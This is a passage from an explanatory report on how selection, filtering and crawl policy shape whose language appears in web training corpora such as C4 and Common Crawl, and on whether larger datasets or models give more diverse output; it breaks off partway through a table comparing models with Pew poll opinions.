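This reply doesn't refute the 2021 claim, but it makes the claim less important for some users. A speaker of the dialect who asks a model to write in it benefits from coverage, but someone who asks an ordinary question and doesn't think to request another perspective gets the default one.

### Big samples that mislead

Pollsters have the same problem when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares the bias in training text to a fault in a survey's sampling frame, the list from which pollsters choose people to survey. A telephone directory, for example, leaves out everyone without a listed number, and calling more numbers from it won't reach them.

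Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much damage such selection does. If a dataset contains a fraction f of a population, then the error in its average is

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ on the question. The middle term depends on the quantity of data and falls to zero as the dataset grows to include everyone. The first term, ρ, measures the quality of the data. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the dataset. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to respond. The identity is exact for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

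Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. By his rough guess, all the polls in the final weeks together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From the results of one large survey, he estimated that ρ for saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. This looks negligible. In a tied race, it would mean that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered the polls, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. With σ equal to 0.5, as it is for an even split, the error is

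−0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

so the polls would understate Trump's support by 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size, since √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025. The 2.3 million responses are therefore worth about 400 random ones. An analyst who mistook them for a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, and would be confident in the wrong answer. In Meng's words, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

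Ten times as many responses would not help if the imbalance persisted. If 9.5% of Trump's supporters and 10.5% of the others replied, Trump's share of the 23 million responses would still be 47.5%, and the full set would still be only as accurate as 400 random responses.

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found an example of large but unrepresentative samples in COVID-19 surveys from early 2021. One survey, run through Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. According to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), by April it was worth fewer than ten responses from a random sample. A poll of 1,000 people came close to the official figures. Its organisers had taken care to balance the sample by education, race and party, and had given tablets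 with internet access to people who were not online.

Applying Meng's identity to training text is an analogy. In the worked example, the group's share of the corpus is 6.5%, while its true share is 20%. If the corpus were used only to estimate that share by counting pages, its 12.84 million pages would give an estimate about as accurate as nine random pages would. But a language model learns how text varies with context rather than computing a single average, so it can learn a group's way of writing from a corpus in which the group is rare. There is also no equivalent of an election result to check the corpus against, and no agreement about which population it should represent. Meng insists that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

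Pollsters often correct a sample by giving more weight to people who were less likely to respond. Meng shows that this usually reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the analyst has to estimate how likely each person was to respond, and the sample contains only people who did. A corpus is harder to correct this way, because its makers rarely know who wrote a page, let alone who might have written one and didn't.

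The identity also gives some support to the argument for larger datasets, because the error vanishes when a dataset includes everyone. An anonymous reviewer told Rogers that training sets had become so large that they were no longer samples but "the entire data universe". Rogers answered that this would be true only if the data included everything that people say and write. Nobody has collected all of that, and she hoped for ethical reasons that nobody ever would. Crawls miss private conversations and most of what people write inside closed platforms such as Facebook, and some people are better able than others to keep their words out of a crawl. Even a corpus of every public web page could therefore be a small and peculiar sample of human language.

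### Old text and new views

A corpus also selects by date, because it contains only what people had written before the crawl. This causes value-lock, the persistence of older views that Bender and colleagues warned about. In 2021, Google presented Switch-C, a model trained on C4, which came from a crawl made in April 2019. The model's training text therefore contained nothing about the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 or the changes in language and attitudes that followed.

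A larger corpus may underrepresent recent changes in language even more if the extra text comes from archives. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of 20 years, and everyone adopts a new term for some group at the start of the last year. Only 5% of the text was written after the change, although nobody uses the old term any more. Adding the same amount of text from each of the previous 20 years cuts that share to 2.5%.

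Retraining on recent pages only partly solves the problem, because little is written about some movements. Bender and colleagues cited research showing that news organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests and cover dramatic or violent ones, usually critically. A model that learned about a movement from such reports would have a distorted picture of it, even if the reports were up to date.

The 2021 paper's expectation that companies would seldom retrain their models has proved less accurate. By 2026 the leading developers were releasing several models a year, though a new model may reuse an old one's pretraining. Chatbots could also look up recent pages. The proportions of different usages in the training text don't fully determine what a model learns either, because people write about changes in language as well as making them. A model can learn from a few articles that a term has become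 offensive, even if most of its training text uses that term innocently, though it may not apply that knowledge by default.

Value-lock also affects researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) warns that a model trained on a snapshot may become less accurate as the population changes, and recommends regularly checking it against new human answers. These checks would reveal a loss of accuracy even if nobody knew its cause.

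### Should a model mirror language as people use it?

Goldberg's other criticism was that the paper took, without admitting it, the political position that models should reflect the world as it should be. He considered it at least as reasonable to want a model that reflects the language in its corpus, including slurs and prejudice. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians may want a model of a past society with its biases intact, and a novelist may need a character who talks like a bigot. Goldberg preferred to deal with harmful output case by case, in the application that uses the model.

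The two sides are closer on slurs than this suggests. Bender and colleagues complained that C4's word list removed text in which people reclaim slurs, so they weren't asking for models that had never seen one. Some commenters on Goldberg's essay thought he was attacking a position the paper didn't take, and he accepted that the paper's passage on harms could be read as advice to careful users. His approach also has some experimental support. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

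Goldberg and a commenter called MadamePratolungo disagreed about whose language a model should mirror. She objected that he had treated the part of the internet that a crawler can reach as "the world as it is". Goldberg replied that he had meant only that a model should reflect its training data, so one trained on text from Reddit should reflect how people write on Reddit. He acknowledged that models probably failed to do even this accurately, because they tended to exaggerate what was common and play down what was rare. MadamePratolungo answered that such a model misleads people who want reliable information. She wrote that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent.

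Goldberg's reply is consistent, but it gives up most of the appeal of treating a model as a mirror. A faithful model of Reddit is useful to someone studying Reddit, but companies sell language models to everyone as general-purpose tools. Rogers accepted Goldberg's point for research but rejected it for such products, arguing that there is no "language in general" for a model to reflect. A corpus of British English containing only Londoners' speech would misrepresent the rest of the country, and a crawl has the same fault on a larger scale. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) proposes calling such systems "corpus models" instead. People would then expect a model to share the biases of its corpus, which may surprise them in something called a language model.

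### Who should choose the text?

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to choose what goes into a corpus instead of collecting everything and then trying to remove the worst. They recommended seeking out communities that are under-represented online. As a precedent, they pointed to movements to decolonise education, which have turned to oral histories because colonial views dominate the written record.

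Lissack (2021), in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, attacked this proposal, working from a draft circulating in December 2020. Lissack, a philosopher of science, praised the authors for asking whether bigger models are better, but called their paper advocacy presented as research. He listed twelve assumptions that he thought they had left unstated, including that the dominance of English is a problem even where everyone speaks English, and that some people are wise enough to choose the data. He also objected that the authors listed harms without weighing them against benefits and ignored the drawbacks of curation. A hand-picked collection, he argued, can easily lose faint but important signals, and a model trained on one could become a censor if someone used it to monitor what scientists discuss.

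The selection argument depends on hardly any of these assumptions. Someone who is content with the dominance of English can still agree that a tenfold larger crawl leaves a group's share unchanged. People's values affect whether they think the missing text matters and who they think should make up for it. Lissack is right that the paper doesn't consider what a small, carefully chosen corpus would leave out, and Werpachowski's example of the Sorbs shows that the loss could be serious. But Lissack's worry about faint signals applies equally to the filters that developers already use. The engineers who adopted a rule that deletes every page containing the word "twink" were also curators, whether or not they saw themselves that way, and their rule loses signals too.

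Rogers argues that curation is unavoidable, since taking whatever text is easiest to collect is also a choice. But deliberate choices can still be bad. Werpachowski pointed out that researchers who think Reddit is trash will include little of it, and that social scientists of every political persuasion have misjudged communities they thought they understood. Rogers asks developers to record whose language a corpus contains so that people can judge whether it suits their purpose, but she doesn't claim that there is a correct mixture.

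## What have audits of web training data found, and has curation changed it?

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) measured whose pages C4's list of banned words had removed. Researchers have since audited several corpora and filters, usually by running a developer's filter on text whose origins they partly know and checking what it discards.

### A list of banned words

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without its filters.

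| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the banned-word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4 itself) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed less than 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text. The documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it left, probably because a single listed word removes a whole page and a long page is more likely to contain one. A long history of the gay rights movement is therefore more likely to be removed than a short news item about it.

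The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most contained offensive or sexual material, but 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones did not.

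To compare dialects, they used a program trained on 60 million tweets matched with census data on race and ethnicity. The program had learned which words are typical of each group.

| Variety of English | Share that the list removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

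The removal rates are very unequal, but they explain only a little of the final imbalance. C4 has about 256,000 documents in African American English, or 0.07% of 365 million. If the list removed 42% of such documents, there were about 440,000 before, so without the list their share would have been 0.11% of 395 million. Most of the shortage arose earlier, through who publishes web pages, which pages the crawler collects and what C4's other filters remove. Some of it also comes from the method, which classifies documents by dialect and not by author, so a Black journalist's report in standard English counts as white-aligned.

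Dodge and colleagues also looked up where a sample of 175,000 pages was hosted and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were 340 hosted in India and three in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Using server location probably exaggerates the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia.

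Which groups lose mentions when a corpus is filtered depends heavily on the filter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested C4's list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The sample left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these percentages don't apply to all sentences mentioning these groups. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). The filters differed even more on mentions of Central Americans, of which C4's list flagged 99.3% and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4%.

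Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so this figure isn't an error rate for filters in general.

### Writing that resembles Wikipedia

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the filter's reference collection (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) from a random sample of Common Crawl, then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of writing, and a school's address can be matched to its neighbourhood's wealth and education levels.

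For the 968 schools with enough data, they estimated how the average score, which runs from 0 to 1, varied with each factor when the others stayed the same:

score = −0.069 × (rural share of the county) + 0.059 × (share of adults with degrees) + 0.010 × log₂(home value) + 0.006 × log₂(number of students) + …

Take two imaginary public schools. One is in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and has 2,000 students. The other is in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $200,000, and has 500 students. The first school's expected score is higher by

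0.069 + 0.059 × 0.4 + 0.010 × 2 + 0.006 × 2 ≈ 0.125

No single factor contributes much, as Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge. But OpenAI's way of using the scores could magnify a small difference. Instead of setting a cutoff, it drew a random number for each page, so that a page with score s survived with probability

P(kept) = (2 − s)^−9

An article that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance of entering the corpus. An article that scores 0.375, an eighth of the scale lower, has half that chance, 1.3%.

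Together, the factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers scored well. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher (out of 100) than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher.

These preferences are harder to defend because the filter's scores matched poorly with three other standards of quality that Gururangan and colleagues checked. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Scores for essays from an English-language exam depended mainly on the question answered and were only weakly linked to the examiners' marks. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The filter measures similarity to its reference collection, so "quality" is a misleading name for its scores.

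### Ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the narrow genre of school newspapers. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page on which a person or organisation introduces themselves, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location where they could, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most filters they simulated two policies, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth.

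Under the first policy, a copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Under the second, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers'. A filter trained only on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers'. This directly supports the suggestion in the 2021 paper that Reddit users' tastes affect the selection of pages they have never seen.

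Several results contradicted the researchers' expectations. They had predicted that filters would favour organisations, which can afford editors, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals, even among pages on the same topic. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower on all five trained quality filters, but the relationship was small.

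Geography mattered most for the programs that check whether a page is in English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages were in English but full of foreign names, and others gave the same content in two languages. Adding a Korean translation to an English page therefore lowers its chance of inclusion.

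Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger. They also point out that not everyone wants to be in a training corpus, so some people may be glad that a filter removed their pages.

### What the crawler never collects

Filters can only remove what Common Crawl has collected. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how it chooses pages. Since 2017 it has relied mostly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links. A site x receives the score

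H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other sites y

where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site with a high score is more likely to enter the crawl, and more of its pages do.

Suppose twenty older people who blog about age discrimination, the 2021 paper's example, link only to one another. Each blog scores 19. If a news site that a million other sites link to then mentions one of them, that blog's score jumps to at least

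1 + 1,000,000 / 2 = 500,001

So a link from a well-connected site counts for far more than a community's links among its own members.

Common Crawl's database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and each monthly crawl collected about three billion of them. About half of those had been in an earlier crawl. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would be worse, because it would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. Limiting the crawl is a reasonable way to avoid spam, but the bloggers' pages would also be among the lower-ranked ones.

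Common Crawl's archive lacks some large parts of the web because their owners block its crawler. Facebook has long blocked it, and a growing number of publishers, including The New York Times, now do too, to keep their work out of AI training. Common Crawl's staff reject the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet, and an engineer there called it "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist.

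### The languages of Common Crawl

In the July 2026 crawl, 40.6% of pages were mainly in English, 1.3% in Turkish, and about 0.7% each in Persian and Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists slightly older figures alongside each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column here divides each language's share of pages by its share of speakers.

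| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German have more per speaker. German has about twenty times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Smaller languages are much less well represented. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, reports that Khmer, the language of Cambodia, accounts for 0.009% of pages, or one for every 4,500 in English. Tagalog has about the same share, partly because people in the Philippines mostly use English online.

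All these figures depend on CLD2, the program that Common Crawl uses to label languages. *M-GATE* warns that CLD2 probably undercounts Arabic substantially, because of the language's many dialects and its script. English may be overcounted relative to the web as a whole. Baack notes that Common Crawl's computers are in the United States, so multilingual sites tend to send them the English version. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* that 15% of websites offer several languages, five on average. OBDILCI puts English at only about 20% of web pages, though that estimate is contested.

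A small share can still contain a lot of text, as Persian shows. Mortazavi and colleagues list a public Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, about a quarter of what GPT-3 trained on across all languages. They argue that Persian lacks particular kinds of text more than text overall. It has plenty of news, blogs and web pages, but few clinical notes, contracts or private conversations. It also lacks some of the labelled examples that developers need for post-training and testing. A larger crawl would mostly add more news and blogs.

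### Has the spread improved?

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced the origins of nearly 4,000 public datasets. The text collections they studied are for post-training, not pretraining, so they provide no direct evidence about web crawls, but they show what happened where people choose the data deliberately.

The number of languages and countries rose every year, to more than 600 languages and 67 countries by 2024. To measure how evenly the data was spread among them, Longpre and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For n countries with amounts x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, it is

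G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all countries have the same amount of text and close to 1 if one country has nearly all of it. For the countries of the organisations that made text datasets, it was 0.92. North American and European organisations accounted for 93% of the text, and African and South American ones for less than 0.2%. Almost none of the Gini coefficients had improved significantly since 2013. The exception was the one for language families, because a few large multilingual projects had spread text more evenly among them.

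Longpre and colleagues call the rising count of countries an illusion of progress. This is too harsh if coverage matters in its own right. The first usable dataset in a language may help its speakers greatly yet leave the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, unchanged or even higher. If four countries have 97, 1, 1 and 1 units of text, the coefficient is 0.72. When a fifth country contributes its first unit, the coefficient rises to 0.76. If the calculation had included the fifth country from the start, with zero units, the coefficient would have fallen slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

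Nguyen and Ploeger argued in 2025 that researchers in language processing pay a lot of attention to diversity but have done little to work out how to measure it, and that they need help from other disciplines. Ecologists, for example, have long distinguished the number of species in a forest from how evenly the animals are divided among them. One of their measures is the effective number of types,

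1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ to pₙ are the shares. A corpus that is 95% English, with 100 other languages sharing the rest equally, has 101 languages but an effective number of 1.1. A corpus that is 40% English, with nine others sharing the rest, has only ten languages but an effective number of 5. Someone who speaks one of the 91 languages missing from the second corpus would still prefer the first. Neither measure registers whether the English text comes from one social class or many, so a developer who calls a corpus "diverse" should say which property it has and how they measured it.

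### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for undocumented datasets that are too large to document afterwards. The term suggests that putting off the work makes it harder. Dataset builders can easily record where a page came from when they collect it, but this may be impossible once the page is one of 365 million.

Dodge and colleagues audited C4 to supply some of this missing documentation. They found that the corpus's largest single source was a website of patents, some of them machine-translated from other languages. They also estimated that about 92% of a sample of pages had been written in the previous decade. A corpus of this size can therefore be partly documented. But they could not report who had written the text, as the usual guidelines for smaller datasets recommend, and that gap can never be completely filled because web pages rarely include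 the information.

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers also document what they leave out, which requires keeping the unfiltered text or being able to rebuild it. Google had published the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so the team released its copies.

Documentation can also help developers choose sources. In C4 as a whole, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was no gap in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could therefore reduce this bias by changing the mix of sources, though the researchers doubted that anyone could control many biases at once this way.

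But developers have kept using datasets with published faults. Dodge and colleagues advised against using banned-word lists in 2021. Three years later, Baack found that developers still relied on a few ready-made versions of Common Crawl, including C4, whose makers had not revised them in response to criticism. Even BigScience, a research collaboration set up to build a more open and multilingual corpus, included filtered Common Crawl text because it feared that its model would otherwise be hard to compare with earlier ones.

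### Corpora built for test scores and corpora built for breadth

Developers have become much more selective about training text since 2021, but mostly to improve models' test performance, not for the reason Bender and colleagues had in mind. To choose a filter, developers train small models on differently filtered text and keep the filter whose model does best on standard tests.

The company Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, by having a language model rate sample pages for educational value, training a classifier on the ratings, and keeping about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. In its comparison, this raised a model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. DCLM, another corpus from 2024, kept roughly the tenth of pages that a classifier scored highest. The classifier's examples of good text were instructions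 with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

These gains are real, and a model that is better at science is useful to people everywhere. But the filters remove more than nine-tenths of the text, and neither classifier scores a page higher for being unlike the others. Lucy and colleagues did not test these two filters, but their results suggest that they would remove the most from topics far from the examples of good text. Stricter filtering does not always raise scores. Gururangan and colleagues cite an experiment in which aggressive use of a filter like GPT-3's made a model worse at other tasks.

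Hugging Face's FineWeb2 dataset covers more than a thousand languages. Ordinary filters are designed for English. A rule that rejects pages whose average word is too long, for example, will reject good pages in a language that builds long compound words. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes how Hugging Face adjusted such limits to each language. It compared four ways of doing so, ruled out any setting that would make a single filter remove over 75% of some language's text, and chose among the rest by training models and testing them. Using test scores therefore need not reduce breadth, since here the tests helped to choose filters that suited more languages. But filtering can't create text, so a language with few pages on the web still has few afterward.

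The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering pipelines remove minority dialects and smaller languages because language-identification programs are unreliable on them. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) tests such programs on 109 languages and was built with the help of groups that speak them.

The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the Swiss model Apertus with the Swiss national supercomputing centre in 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Roughly 40% of the tokens were in languages other than English, a smaller share than in Common Crawl. The developers published the means to reconstruct the data, so outsiders can inspect it. To respect publishers' wishes, they also removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text dated from before the opt-out.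 Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming than the leading models of its time, though many things besides the data could explain that.

Openly licensed training data is not necessarily broad. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on it did better than those trained on other openly licensed collections. But its curation focused on English and used a classifier to remove text in other languages. It also applied DCLM's quality classifier to web pages, but with a threshold low enough to remove only very noisy text.

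Common Crawl has begun some curation of its own. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports that since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for websites in languages other than English, and that 67 people had contributed over 4,700 addresses. The crawler can follow links from these addresses, so they may lead to many more pages. In a June 2026 update, Skrenta, the executive director, wrote that the dataset should represent the open web's languages, communities and cultures. This is a change from 2023, when the director told Baack that users should do the sorting. English still made up two-fifths of the pages in July 2026, so the curation has not yet changed the totals much.

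These audits cover corpora that outsiders can examine, but the leading companies disclose much less about theirs. OpenAI published a fair amount about GPT-3's training text in 2020, which is why Gururangan and colleagues could copy its filter. According to Baack, OpenAI gave no such information for GPT-4, and Meta gave none for Llama 2, citing competition. The best evidence about filters therefore comes from C4, the copy of GPT-3's filter, and corpora that researchers built in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has solved the problems these audits found or made them worse. A company could publish removal rates by dialect, topic and country, as Dodge and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues did, without releasing any of its training text.

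## Do larger datasets and models give more diverse answers?

To find out how size affects diversity, researchers have to vary size and keep everything else the same. Few have done this with text because training large models is expensive. The cleanest experiment on dataset size used captioned images, as did an earlier audit that seems to show the opposite.

### More pictures from the web

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compares two public collections of web images, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which hold about 400 million and 2 billion images, each with a short description from its web page. The researchers used a program to estimate how likely descriptions were to be hateful, aggressive or aimed at particular people, testing 3.2 million from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. An earlier version of the paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For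 Data-Swamps* (2023), reports that 0.298% of the descriptions tested from the smaller collection scored above 50% in at least one of these categories, compared with 0.344% from the larger one. That is a relative rise of about 15%, though the later version puts it at nearly 12%. At the earlier version's rates, the full collections would contain roughly 1.2 million and 6.9 million such descriptions.

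A bigger crawl can be a worse one, but size may not have been the cause here. The makers of both collections kept an image only if CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, rated the pair highly enough. They lowered the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the rise. The ratings from the program used to detect hate are also debatable. It gave a 90% probability of hate to an arguably just partisan headline, which claimed that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants.

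*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared datasets of different sizes that had all gone through the same filter. The Google DeepMind team collected 100 billion images with text from the web and removed little except harmful pictures and personal information. They then drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion, which had nearly the same mix of material as the full set, so only the amount differed. Every model processed 100 billion examples in training, which meant 100 passes through the smallest set and one through the largest. The table gives the largest model's error rates on five of the tests.

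| Test | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding a photo's caption (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Recognising landmarks worldwide (Google Landmarks) | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Guessing which country an object was photographed in (GeoDE) | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Guessing where a household photo was taken (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

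ImageNet and COCO are standard tests that mostly show Western life. Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion images made no significant difference to results on such tests (p = 0.9), but it clearly improved results on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the amount of data had no effect. Rarer languages also gained more than common ones. Telugu, which tens of millions of people in India speak, made up 0.036% of the data, or about 3.6 million examples in the 10-billion-image set and 36 million in the 100-billion-image set.

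This result supports what defenders of scaling say about coverage. Telugu's share of the data didn't change, so the improvement must have come from having more data. The first 10 billion images already included plenty of dogs and cars, but not enough of the things that rarely appear on the web. On the standard tests alone, the extra 90 billion images would have looked nearly worthless.

The same paper's results on filtering support the critics. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion high-quality English pairs, and compared the resulting model with one trained on a random English sample of the same size. The model trained on filtered data did better on the Western-centred tests and worse on cultural diversity. A second filter, which they trained themselves, also reduced diversity. A developer who judged filters only by the standard tests would therefore have chosen the CLIP filter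 without noticing the loss of diversity.

More data also did not reduce some biases. When the models had to label random pictures "male" or "female", they labeled about 85% of them "male" at every dataset size. One would expect this if the bias comes from the proportions of different content in the data, because random sampling does not change them. When the researchers did change the proportions, by raising each of seven rare languages to 1% of the data, results in those languages improved considerably, while results in common languages got slightly worse.

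These models match pictures with text and don't write answers. A model can recognise a Telugu caption but never mention anything from Telugu culture unless asked, so the experiment provides little evidence about default output.

### Do larger models repeat themselves more?

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested the diversity of default output by giving 20 chatbots prompts that different people would answer in many ways, such as a request to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A classifier, trained on the researchers' own judgements, then counted how many answers were different enough that someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. Five of GPT-4o's names for the filly included "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" twice and "Luna Mist", while eight of the researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter,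 Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

The researchers also calculated a usefulness score out of 10, which gives credit for good answers but none for repeating an earlier one.

| Model | Parameters | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
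| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Larger models mostly gave fewer different answers, but some of the small models' variety is of little use. The smallest Llama gave the most different answers and had the lowest usefulness score in the table, presumably because many of its answers were bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports instead that larger models generally show more diversity of meaning, and attributes this partly to the higher quality of their answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that uniqueness falls and quality rises with model size, and that medium-sized models did best on a measure combining the two. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether bad answers should count towards diversity.

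Variety matters more when people use a model to find things out. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, including general subjects such as democracy and people and events from 12 countries. They broke 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

exp(−sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

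where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Like the ecologists' measure described earlier, this gives an effective number of types.

Small models scored about 219 higher for diversity than medium-sized ones on average, and large models about 186 lower, against a baseline of about 910. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same few facts. But newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 2,621. Changes between generations seem to have mattered more than size. The first 40 results of a Google search scored higher than any model, at 3,110. When the models could use search results, their scores rose by about 657.

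The extra variety was uneven across countries. For topics from eight countries, the researchers checked whether the models' claims appeared in the English Wikipedia or in the local-language one. Claims from the English version were significantly better represented for five countries, and claims from the local version for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, which probably accounts for part of this.

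### Whose opinions do models express?

Opinion polls offer a human standard to compare models with. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models and compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score for each question is

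1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of choices, in order from, say, "a great deal" to "not at all", and W is how many steps along the scale the average answer would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

The table shows the scores of three OpenAI models. The first two are base models, and ada is much smaller than the other. OpenAI trained the third, text-davinci-003, further on human feedback.

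| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
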